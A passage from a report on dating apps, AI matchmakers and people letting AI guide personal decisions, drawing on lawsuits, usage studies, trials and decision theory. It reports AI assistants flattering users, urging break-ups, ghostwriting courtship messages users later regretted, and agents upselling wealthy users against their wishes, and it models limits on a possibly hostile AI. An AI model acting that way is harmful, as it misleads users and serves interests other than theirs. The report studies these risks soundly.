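The first risk Bumble lists for investors is that its revenue could suffer if members leave, use its apps less or do not become paying users. Its key measures are the number of paying users, about 3.6 million across its apps in 2025, and the average revenue from each. A manager trying to improve those figures would have no direct reason to care how many couples stayed together. But companies list such risks partly to protect themselves legally, and the filings do not show that either company makes matching worse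 on purpose.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Match Group in 2019 over how it sold and cancelled subscriptions. According to Mondaq, Match.com had promised some customers six free months if they failed to "meet someone special", and the agency said the company had not properly disclosed the conditions. The agency also accused the company of locking people out of accounts they had paid for and making subscriptions hard to cancel.

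Match Group agreed to pay $14 million, explain the guarantee's terms and make cancelling simple. It said it admitted no liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025). A judge issued the order on 13 August 2025, as *Owner of Match.com, OkCupid, Other Dating Sites Will Pay $14M* (2025) reported, but the FTC's own page still lists the case as pending.

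The case involved the same incentives, although it was not about the matching itself. A real guarantee would give a company a reason to find people partners within six months, and restrictive conditions weaken that reason. Making it hard to cancel can also earn a company as much as delaying a match. In the earlier example, a user who found a partner after five months but took two more to cancel would pay $210 instead of $150.

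A lawsuit filed on Valentine's Day 2024 bears more directly on whether apps delay good matches. *Dateless?* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that users accused Match Group of filling its apps with addictive features that encourage compulsive use. *Tinder, Hinge Lawsuit Claims Dating Apps Are Intentionally Designed to Be Addictive* quotes their claim that the apps kept people in a "perpetual pay-to-play loop". Gieselmann notes that the complaint also objected to notifications that play on the fear of missing a match.

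*Tinder, Hinge Seek Arb. In 'Preposterous' Addictive Apps Suit* (Berg, 2024) reports that Match Group called the allegations "preposterous" and said the users had agreed to arbitration when they signed up. Top Class Actions reported that the company also argued that countless people had deleted its apps after starting relationships through them. The judge put the case on hold and sent the claims to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (MLex, 2025) reports that the court case has since ended.

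The court never decided whether the apps were addictive. Match Group's answer does not settle the question either, because an app can help many people find partners and still keep others searching longer than necessary. In a survey of 500 dating app users that Wu and Padmanabhan cite, 36% had found a relationship of at least six months through an app. Nobody can tell whether that is a success or a failure without knowing how many would have found one with better matching.

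A company could provide much better evidence by publishing tests of its own algorithms. If one version led to more lasting relationships but fewer renewed subscriptions, whether the company kept that version would show which result it valued more.

### AI matchmakers and general assistants

Known charges for each date, like the $15 that Marie Lansley was unwilling to pay. At that price, if each date has a 5% chance of leading to a lasting relationship, a user on average needs 20 dates and pays $300. If the chance is 10%, the average falls to $150. Known therefore earns less from each user as its matching improves, as it would with a subscription.

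Known also has a reason to oversell its introductions, because it writes the summaries that help users decide and earns nothing if either person declines. It could reduce this conflict of interest by charging less for the first date and more if the couple chose to meet again, though couples could avoid the second charge by arranging the next date themselves.

Fortune (2026) reported that Bumble hoped having its AI explain each match would get people to meet in person sooner, and that investors liked the idea. Antler and colleagues' model suggests why a subscription company might welcome earlier dates even if they did not lead to more lasting couples.

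An AI interviewer may also learn what someone would pay. Half an hour of talk about a divorce, a good salary and a wish for children before 40 gives the company a fair idea of how much a good introduction is worth to that person. In Gieselmann's model, charging each person based on that value removes the company's reason to delay good matches, but the company takes most of the benefit. According to Match Group's filing, New York now requires companies to disclose when they use algorithms to set prices.

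Companies that offer general AI assistants have different incentives because they usually earn nothing from a match. A company that charges a monthly fee for help with work, travel and cooking as well as dating loses little when a user finds a partner. It may still want users to keep coming back, which could affect the assistant's advice in other ways, such as by making it more flattering.

Advertising and partner deals could bring the conflict back. Suppose an assistant's developer earns $20 whenever a user joins one dating service and nothing when the user joins another that would suit them better. The developer would gain by recommending the worse service. A dating service that sponsors an assistant would also benefit if the assistant encouraged people to leave their partners, and a company that sells couples' therapy would benefit if they stayed.

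People can discount a clearly labelled advert beside an answer more easily than a payment that changes the answer. Someone who asks whether to end a relationship sees only one reply and can't know what the assistant would have written without the sponsor's payment. The assistant could also favour a sponsor without saying anything false, by leaving out a cheaper service or a reason to wait.

Researchers could test for this by giving a model the same personal questions many times, with and without instructions that mention a sponsor. They could count how often it recommended the sponsor, left out a better option or failed to disclose the sponsorship. They would need to include questions about relationships, because a model that recommends flights fairly might still favour a sponsor when a lonely user asks where to look for a partner.

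## What happens when people let AI guide personal decisions

People also ask general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about the partners, jobs and families they already have. They can ignore the answer, so this counts as advice, the mildest degree of delegation. But some people follow it almost word for word.

### How often people ask

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so as many as 160 million people could be doing this.

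Such questions make up a much smaller share of what people type. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. In Anthropic's study of Claude from the same year, 2.9% of conversations were emotional, ranging from advice on conflicts to companionship. These figures are compatible with the 20% because someone who asks about a marriage once a month may send hundreds of other messages in between.

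None of the figures separates life-defining choices from small ones, so a question about leaving a husband counts the same as one about what to write in a birthday card.

### How often users hand over the decision

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025 for ones in which users did more than ask for an opinion. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers worked from grouped summaries. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales.

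| Risk to the user | What counts as moderate | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Forming false beliefs | The AI supports a doubtful belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Adopting the AI's moral judgements | The user regularly asks it who is right or wrong | The user systematically relies on its moral judgement |
| Handing over decisions and actions | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

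The last scale measures how much of their life a user lets AI decide more than how important each decision is. Someone who asked Claude whether to get married, and simply did what it recommended, would probably get a moderate rating at most, while someone who asked it what to eat, wear and text could get a higher one.

Severe ratings were rare on all three scales. The most common were for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for handing over decisions were less common but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000, or between 150 and 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The researchers also grouped 13,172 conversations rated moderate or severe for handing over decisions, which would be just under 0.9% of the total.

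Conversations about personal subjects carried more risk. About 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle rated moderate or higher on at least one of the three scales, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Relationships were also the most common subject when users handed over decisions. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users asked what to say, accepted the text with few or no changes, and came back for the next message. The recipients had not agreed to this and may not have known that an AI system wrote the messages.

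In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500, the researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values after following Claude's lead. Some users had sent messages Claude wrote to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users still tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those rated moderate or severe on any of the three scales got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell well below average only when there were also signs that the user had acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it.

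This matters because companies use people's ratings to train their models. A company that rewarded whatever users liked at the time could end up with an assistant that takes over more of their decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic uses in training on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often the assistant did so. The scoring model was therefore better than raw approval ratings, but it did little to discourage the problem.

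### What the conversations leave out

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could misjudge how much a person relies on Claude. A woman who asks Claude whether to accept a proposal may already have discussed it with her sister for months, in which case Claude's answer is one opinion among several and the method could overestimate her reliance. Another may ask a new question in a new conversation every day, and the method could underestimate her reliance because no single conversation shows the extent of it.

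Sharma and colleagues also could not observe what users valued. A shy man who sends an AI-drafted message because he agrees with every word looks much like a man who sends it because he has stopped thinking for himself. The researchers therefore describe most of their results as potential for harm. They do not treat all deference as harmful, and whether handing over a decision is wrong in itself is a separate question.

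The figure of 0.018% is probably too low, because regret is especially easy to miss. A user who ended a relationship on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later would appear in the data only if they returned to the same conversation to say so.

The ratings are rough. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The results also come from one company's assistant, and other assistants may attract different users or behave differently with them.

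### A trial of AI advice

The conversations cannot show whether AI advice helps people. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. In July 2025, each person chose health, career or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

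Eight of the nine groups discussed a personal problem, and the ninth discussed a hobby. For the eight, the model's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps, and whether they included personal details about the participant, with one group for each combination.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the model said they had followed its advice. Giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other instructions made no clear difference.

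In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, which makes the 75.6% less striking. Some people in both groups may have wanted to please the researchers or misremembered what they did. Others may have already planned to do what the model suggested, such as calling a brother, and could truthfully say they had followed the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. They had an AI model rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People said they had followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

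But the trial included almost no life-defining choices. Marriage and divorce were at the top of its scale for judging consequences, and only seven people fell into the highest band of the combined measure. People who readily follow advice to update a CV might be much more careful about advice to get divorced.

People may also judge the reasons an AI gives for its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was poorly justified. That would protect people from poorly argued advice, but not from bad advice that sounds reasonable.

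### Well-being after the advice

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was close to zero, at −0.02 on a combined score from ten questionnaires (95% range −0.07 to 0.04). Unlike most comparisons of arranged and self-chosen marriages, this trial was large enough to show that a sizeable average difference is unlikely.

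At the follow-up, people whose model had their personal details did slightly better than people whose model did not, but no better than the group given advice about a hobby. People who followed the advice felt better than those who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so people who act on suggestions may have been more likely to improve anyway.

The result does not mean that AI advice is useless, because someone who spent 20 minutes planning a career change in July would see few results by the end of the month. The trial also had no group that took the same problem to a friend or a counsellor, so it can't show whether people would have done better with human advice.

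The study also doesn't show that ordinary chatbots are safe, because the researchers used a separate AI model to block potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The professionals whose judgements trained that safeguard showed only slight to fair agreement about which advice was harmful, which suggests that there is often no obvious standard for good personal advice.

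### When a coin gives the advice

Advice can help because the adviser knows something, or because it gets an undecided person to act. A coin toss contains no information about the decision, so it isolates the second effect. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) invited people who were struggling with a decision to toss a virtual coin on his website. If the result was to make a change, he encouraged them to do so within two months; otherwise, he asked them to leave things as they were for at least that long. He surveyed them after two and six months.

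The site recorded 22,511 usable coin tosses in 2013 and early 2014. About 8,000 were about important questions, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or have a child. On these questions, people told to make a change were 11 percentage points more likely to make it than people told not to. The effect on smaller matters, such as going on a diet, was about three times as large.

If people are good at judging when to make a change, those who are truly undecided should end up about equally happy whichever way the coin sends them. But after six months, people told to make an important change were about 0.241 points happier on a ten-point scale than those told not to. Suppose the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. The whole gap must then come from the 11.2 people in every 100 who changed because of the coin, so the change made them happier by an average of

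0.241 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.2 points

Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes. The table shows his estimates for several questions after six months, with ranges calculated from his margins of error.

| Question | Effect of the coin on the share who made the change | Estimated effect of the change on happiness | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | +11 points | +2.2 | +0.9 to +3.4 |
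| Should I quit my job? | +7 points | +5.2 | +0.7 to +9.7 |
| Should I break up? | +16 points | +2.7 | +0.2 to +5.2 |
| Should I have a child? | +19 points | −0.5 | −3.0 to +2.1 |
| Should I propose? | −4 points | −5.1 | −44 to +34 |

The overall result is fairly clear, but the results for individual questions are not. The estimated benefit of ending a relationship ranges from almost nothing to enormous. Only 220 people tossed a coin about proposing, and their answers provide no evidence about whether undecided people should marry.

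The results apply only to people whom a coin toss could sway, so they do not suggest that happily married people should toss a coin about divorce. Levitt also did not ask how the other person in the relationship felt. A man may be happier six months after leaving his girlfriend while she is much less happy.

### Who tossed the coin, and who replied

Levitt found most of his volunteers through the Freakonomics podcast and blog. They tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to consider letting a coin decide whether they quit their jobs, so they probably followed it more often than most people would.

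People who volunteer for such a study may also be unusually slow to make changes, and so have more to gain from a push. Levitt doubts that this explains his results, because he would then expect a clear gain in happiness after two months and did not find one. But even a long-overdue break-up or resignation can be painful at first, so the lack of a clear gain at two months does not rule out this explanation.

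Only about 2,900 of the roughly 8,000 people with an important question appear in the six-month results, partly because the study ended before some of them were due a second survey. In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) used reports from friends and relatives to check who had replied. After two months, 86% of those who had followed the coin answered the survey, and 80% of those who had not. He estimated that this difference in response rates could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour.

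Happiness was harder to check. Friends and relatives agreed that people who had made a change were happier than those who had not, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the change from other differences between the two groups. Levitt also used their reports to test the effect of the coin itself, but the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. The main result therefore depends on people's own accounts, and someone who has just left a long relationship has a motive to believe it was the right decision.

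The coin toss could also have affected happiness directly. A woman who hoped for permission to leave may feel worse when the coin lands on "stay", even if the result doesn't change what she does. Part of the difference in happiness attributed to breaking up would then come from her disappointment with the toss.

Levitt also noticed that some people seemed glad to give up control, perhaps because they expected to feel less regret if the choice was not theirs. His study differs from the experiments in which people were denied a choice, because his volunteers chose to toss the coin and could ignore the result.

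The study suggests a stricter test for AI advice. If people who quit their jobs on a chatbot's advice are happier six months later, the advice may have suited their situation, or they might have been just as happy if a coin toss had prompted them to quit. Researchers could test this by having some undecided people follow a chatbot's advice and others a coin toss. The results would show that the chatbot's judgement had helped only if the people who followed it fared better.

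### Flattery in advice about personal conflicts

A chatbot may influence a decision less than a coin does in one respect, because it often supports what the user already thinks. Myra Cheng, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University, led a study of this tendency, published in *Science* in March 2026. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reported that chatbots tended to side with users who asked about personal matters, even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour.

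Across 11 models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved in 40 of 100 cases, the models would approve in about 60. Part of that gap may arise because studies of this kind often compare chatbots with strangers on internet forums, who may be blunter than a friend would be.

Cheng's team also ran experiments with about 2,400 people. After discussing a conflict with a flattering chatbot, participants were more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. As in Sharma and colleagues' data, users' approval did not reliably indicate whether a conversation had helped them.

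These experiments measured what people intended to do, often after a single conversation, so a man who felt sure of himself after talking to an AI might still apologise to his wife the next day. In the British trial, a model's overall level of flattery did not predict whether people followed its advice. Luettgau and colleagues later analysed the components of flattery separately and found that openly complimenting the user was linked to following advice more often, but this after-the-fact finding needs to be confirmed by another study.

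Companies can reduce the problem. Stanford University (2026) reported that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But more criticism does not guarantee better advice. A woman whose partner controls her money needs an adviser that takes her seriously, and a model trained to always look for her share of the blame could harm her.

### Whether models favour breaking up

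A chatbot that flatters its users will encourage each of them to do what they already want, whether that is to leave a partner or stay. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. But they drew these examples from conversations with severe ratings, so the examples do not show how often Claude recommended leaving overall.

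A chatbot also usually gets only one partner's account. Suppose Nina writes that Tom ignores her, and Tom separately writes that Nina criticises him whenever he speaks. A chatbot that takes each account at face value could tell each of them that they deserve better. Each would then think worse of the other, even though neither had lied.

Researchers could test a model's relationship advice for bias by giving it both partners' accounts of the same relationship, with and without a hint of what the writer wants to do, and comparing its answers with those of experienced counsellors. If the hint changes the advice, the model is fitting its answers to what the user wants. If the model recommends leaving more often than the counsellors do, with or without the hint, it has its own bias towards separation.

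Even then, the counsellors might be wrong. Levitt's result for break-ups suggests that undecided people who leave may be happier for it, so a model that recommended leaving slightly more often than counsellors do would not necessarily make its users less happy. Such a model would be much more dangerous for people who had complained about a partner after one bad evening and had never seriously thought of leaving.

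### What the public finds acceptable

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI, including relying only on AI to find a partner. Participants rated how acceptable each was from 1 to 7. They also said whether it was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it made people less accountable.

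Average ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, with thanking an AI assistant rated most acceptable. The five qualities predicted the average ratings very accurately. This suggests why people might accept AI advice about a relationship but object to AI making the decision. Both could be useful, but a decision made by AI may seem riskier and less natural, and it may be unclear who is responsible if it goes badly.

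Each participant rated only 12 of the 100 uses, so about 70 people rated each one. If their answers varied by about two points, as is typical on a seven-point scale, the average for any single use could be off by half a point either way. Participants also disagreed a good deal. Differences between the uses accounted for about 37% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance.

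People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable. They may have learned that it is less risky than they had thought, or people who already approved of AI may have been more likely to try it. If experience changes people's minds, objections to AI matchmakers could fade as more people use them, but that would not show that the matchmakers choose well.

### What developers want their models to do

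In August 2025, OpenAI said that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving a direct answer. This would leave the decision to the user and reduce the effect of any bias in the model, although a model can still influence people through the questions it asks and the reasons it leaves out.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, lists human agency among five values, along with faithfulness to what people intend, avoiding harm, honesty and care. Under the revision, models should ordinarily treat a user's instructions as the clearest sign of what that user values.

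Doing what a user asks can conflict with protecting his agency. A man who has spent a year deciding whether to propose may ask ChatGPT to stop listing pros and cons and just tell him. Answering would respect his request, but asking another question may better protect his agency. Levitt's results give some support to answering, since a push can help people who have been stuck for a long time, although a marriage is far harder to undo than a diet.

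Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term well-being. It should not flatter them or encourage reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. By that standard, Claude can write a difficult letter for someone who wants help with the wording, but perhaps should not write every message in a courtship.

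Claude cannot easily apply this test within one conversation, because it depends on what the user would think later. But when a user requests a fourth romantic message in a row, Claude could briefly ask whether they would like to draft this one themselves. Some users would find the question helpful and others annoying, and a company that judged it by thumbs-up ratings might soon remove it.

The rules describe how companies want their models to behave, which is not always how the models behave. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, when asked about the *Science* study, pointed to their recent work on reducing flattery. Outsiders could check whether that work has succeeded by asking each new model the same personal questions, and by asking users months later what they decided and whether they still agree with the decision.

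## Weighing a delegate's accuracy, reach and interests

People usually have to decide whether to delegate a choice before they know how good the delegate's judgement is or whose interests the delegate serves. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a decision under uncertainty about the delegate's accuracy and reach, and about how closely its aims match the person's. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which is why people hire financial advisers even though the advisers want fees that their clients would rather not pay.

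### Handing over everything or one task

Suppose Leela's mother wants exactly what Leela wants and considers the same men. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that Leela should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she totally trusts her mother, which means that

E[*X*, given that her mother expects at least *t*] ≥ *t*

for any quantity *X* and any number *t*, where E stands for what Leela would expect. If she learned that her mother expected a marriage to be at least a 7 out of 10, she would have to expect at least a 7 too. The same would have to hold for jobs, houses and everything else.

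The condition is much stricter if Leela's mother might have different aims from Leela. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Leela should hand over everything only if, after learning exactly what her mother believed and wanted, she would find that her mother shared all her preferences between options. A mother who judges men perfectly but cares slightly more than Leela about caste would fail this condition, because she would rank some pair of men in the opposite order from Leela.

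Delegating a single task requires much less agreement. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and has an adviser who always puts it at either 60% or 40%. She is sure that it will rain when he says 60% and stay dry when he says 40%. On a day when he says 60%, he would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, while she would accept if she knew his estimate. But his estimate is always on the correct side of 50%, so she can let him decide on any bet about rain without doing worse than she would alone. Similarly, Leela could let her mother screen suitors without letting her mother choose her career.

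To decide when a limited task is worth handing over, Herrmann and colleagues imagine a series of gambles that each chooser accepts or refuses. They give each chooser a score,

*S* = *L* − *G*

where *L* is the average loss from accepting bad gambles and refusing good ones, and *G* is the average gain from accepting good ones. The person should delegate if the delegate's score is no higher than their own. The two may face different gambles, which is how reach enters the calculation.

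In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to only three boxes of prizes and penalties, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each gets one of their available boxes at random, Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.9. Alice would therefore do better by letting Bob choose for her, even if he charged her 1.

The score can also be misleading, because it counts a missed gain twice, once in *L* and once as a reduction in *G*. Suppose a box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it would lose Alice $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut. Bob charges $50 to decide for her, and can rule out one of the wrong amounts first. The score favors hiring him. But his information helps her only when it rules out the −$400, which happens a quarter of the time and makes the box worth about $117 on average. Even if he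 used it perfectly, she would gain only about $29 on average before paying his fee, which is less than the fee itself. Comparing average gains directly avoids this mistake.

### Ten candidates or a thousand

A simple calculation shows how accuracy and reach trade off when someone chooses a partner. Its accuracy figures are invented, because nobody has measured how well parents, apps or single people judge who would be a good spouse for the single person.

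Suppose a chooser scores *n* candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Scores and true suitability both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and have a correlation of *r*. On average, the chosen candidate is better than a typical one by

*r* × *m*

standard deviations, where *m* is the highest value to expect from *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

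| Who chooses for Leela | Candidates | Accuracy, *r* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 10 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| A delegate with her aims | 100 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| A delegate with her aims | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| A delegate with an equally strong interest of its own | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| A delegate with her aims picks ten, then Leela chooses | 1,000 | 0.30, then 0.50 | about 1.5 |
| A delegate with its own interest picks ten, then Leela chooses | 1,000 | 0.21, then 0.50 | about 1.3 |

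With 1,000 candidates, the delegate does better than Leela even though it judges each man less accurately. It would match her with an *r* of about 0.24, because 0.24 × 3.24 is roughly 0.77.

The delegate may have an interest of its own, such as a fee that varies from match to match. Suppose this interest is unrelated to Leela's and counts as much in the delegate's score as a match's suitability for her. It then acts as extra noise and divides *r* by √2, from 0.30 to 0.21, so Leela would do better alone. If the interest counted about three-quarters as much as suitability, she would do equally well either way.

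Extra candidates help less and less. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.22 to the delegate's expected gain, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.18, whereas doubling *r* always doubles the gain. If *r* is zero, the delegate does no better with a thousand candidates than with one. *r* could easily be zero for compatibility, since questionnaires have predicted almost none of one person's desire for another in particular.

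Leela does best when the delegate draws up a shortlist and she chooses from it, even if the delegate has interests of its own. The estimates for shortlists assume that her mistakes are unrelated to the delegate's. If both overrate charming men, the gain will be smaller.

### When the highest score is a warning

Assuming a bell curve may make a large pool of candidates look safer than it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied picking the candidates with the highest scores when each score is the true value plus an error. If the true values and errors both follow a bell curve, a higher score is still a good sign among the top candidates, though an increasingly weak one. If huge errors are much more common than huge true values, a higher score can become a bad sign.

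*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses an example in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors in their scores. As the required score rises, the average true value of the options that pass falls towards the lowest possible value. Dating profiles could have errors like this, because a swindler who invents a perfect profile can outscore every honest person. A delegate that searches a million profiles for the highest score may therefore be more likely to pick a liar than one that searches a hundred.

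### Consent, dates and a minimum standard

The calculation also assumes that whoever Leela or the delegate picks will agree. Suppose Leela's ten men have already shown interest in her, but only one in ten of the delegate's 1,000 would say yes. If willingness is unrelated to suitability, the delegate effectively has about 100 candidates and an expected gain of 0.75, slightly less than Leela's 0.77. The calculation also leaves out the value of choosing for oneself, which could make Leela's own choice the better option when the expected gains are close.

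It also doesn't let Leela learn anything by meeting a man before she commits. If she can judge him when they meet, she can protect herself by deciding in advance to refuse anyone below a certain standard. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) proved that a well-chosen standard gives a person, on average, at least half of what they would get by examining the same candidates themselves. This holds however much the delegate's aims differ from theirs.

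Suppose Leela's rating of each of ten men is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and having no match counts as 0. If she could examine all ten, her favourite would score 9.1 on average. If a delegate proposes the match instead and she refuses anyone she would rate below 8, there is an 89% chance that at least one man qualifies. Even a delegate who always proposed the worst qualifying man would give her an average of at least 7.1. This holds only if the delegate prefers some match to none and Leela can see how good the proposed man is.

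Delegates can exaggerate, and checking what they say takes time. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both problems and shows that neither relying on the delegate's proposal nor searching alone is always good enough. But if asking the delegate takes no time or money, a person can get at least a third of the best achievable result by either asking for one proposal and checking it before accepting, or searching alone, whichever is better in their situation.

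Leela can easily find out on a few dates whether she enjoys a man's company, but she will learn little about how he would behave if she became ill. Her minimum standard therefore protects her much better against a dull husband than against an unkind one.

### An AI that might be working against its user

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider an AI whose goals are either identical to its user's or the opposite, when the user can't tell which. They compare the best case, in which the goals are identical and the facts are favourable, with the worst case, in which the goals are opposite and the facts suit the AI's goals. The user can limit how many people the AI selects and what information it has about them.

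Their example is about medical treatment, but its numbers also work for a matchmaking service. Suppose 80 of the 180 couples the service is considering would suit each other, but it doesn't know which. A good introduction counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. The service is cautious, so it gives the worst case a weight of five-eighths and the best case three-eighths.

| What the AI may do | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
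|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody is introduced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose 80 couples, using any information | +80 | −80 | −20 |
| Choose 30 couples, using any information | +30 | −30 | −7.5 |
| Choose 30 couples, using limited information | +30 | −10 | +5 |

Cutting the number of introductions from 80 to 30 reduces the possible benefit and the possible harm equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that limits on the number of introductions always have this effect when the AI can use any information, so a cautious service would do best not to use the AI at all.

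Limiting the AI's information can improve the trade-off. In the last row, the AI's information may identify couples who are certain to suit each other, but it can't identify any group in which fewer than a third of the couples would. A loyal AI can still find 30 good couples. A hostile AI that picks 30 couples will include at least 10 good ones, which limits the harm to −10.

When most couples would be a bad match, as here, the AI should have information that identifies clearly good couples but not information that identifies clearly bad ones. When most would be a good match, the reverse is true. If a hostile AI knew which men had been violent, it could choose them. A matchmaker would normally want this information, but the AI would never need it if the service's staff removed violent men first.

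*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy, even when users ask them not to. Withholding a user's income from the agent would help prevent this, although the agent might still guess it from the user's job or address.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that a user who becomes more cautious should first stop relying on the AI in cases where the answer is already fairly clear. If only 10% of introductions of a certain kind succeed, the service can avoid most mistakes by never making them. A loyal AI can help much more, for the same risk, when 44% succeed.

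### What applies to a single marriage

Limits on numbers make sense for a service that introduces thousands of people and can count the results. They are of little use to Leela, who will probably marry once or twice and can't learn much about an AI from so few marriages. She can still limit its access to information about her, refuse its proposals and start with dates she can walk away from.

The stakes also change the calculation. The matchmaking example treats a good introduction and a bad one as equally important, so an introduction is worthwhile if it has more than a 50% chance of success. In general, the chance of success must exceed

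harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

If a bad marriage would harm Leela four times as much as a good one would benefit her, she should accept a proposal only if it has more than an 80% chance of turning out well. For a first date, where she risks only a dull evening, a much lower chance would be enough.

Someone who chooses only once also can't rely on good and bad results averaging out. In the earlier calculation, the delegate with Leela's aims and 1,000 candidates has the highest expected gain of those who choose alone. It would still pick a man who suits her less well than the average candidate about one time in six. Leela would do so about one time in five, and the delegate with its own interest about one time in four. These risks are closer together than one might expect from the average gains.

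Real delegates are rarely as hostile as the AI in Fudenberg and Liang's worst case. A father who wants a daughter-in-law to look after him still wants his son to be happy, and a dating company earns nothing from making its users miserable. Limits designed for a hostile delegate may therefore give up more of the benefits of delegating than necessary. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) offers a less extreme approach for a person who knows which way a delegate leans but not how far. In its model, limits designed for the largest plausible bias also protect against any smaller bias in the same direction.

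### Present wishes or long-term interests

Even a perfectly loyal AI needs to know whether to serve what a person wants now or what would be good for them over many years. Political theorists make a similar distinction between a delegate, who votes as the voters wish, and a trustee, who uses independent judgement about their interests. Here, "delegate" has the broader meaning of anyone who chooses on another's behalf.

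Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when AI models take each role. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 varied American voters, then asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to vote for them on policies. In the wish-following role, a model predicted how each person would vote. In the trustee role, it estimated how much a yes or no vote would benefit the person over time. One version calculated

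*a* × short-term benefit + (1 − *a*) × long-term benefit

and voted for the option with the higher total, so a lower *a* gave more weight to the future.

On policies where experts largely agree, trustees that emphasised the long term usually voted with the experts more often. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On disputed policies, however, the long-term trustees' votes also moved closer to the models' own opinions, matching them 72–83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 57–65% for the wish-following votes. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

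The shift was largest for people whose views differed most from the models'. On disputed policies, votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the models' opinions 19% of the time in the wish-following role and 62% in the trustee role. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

The agreement with experts is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Every model already agreed with the experts on those policies, so a trustee that ignored the voter and followed its own opinion would have improved just as much. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served their interests.

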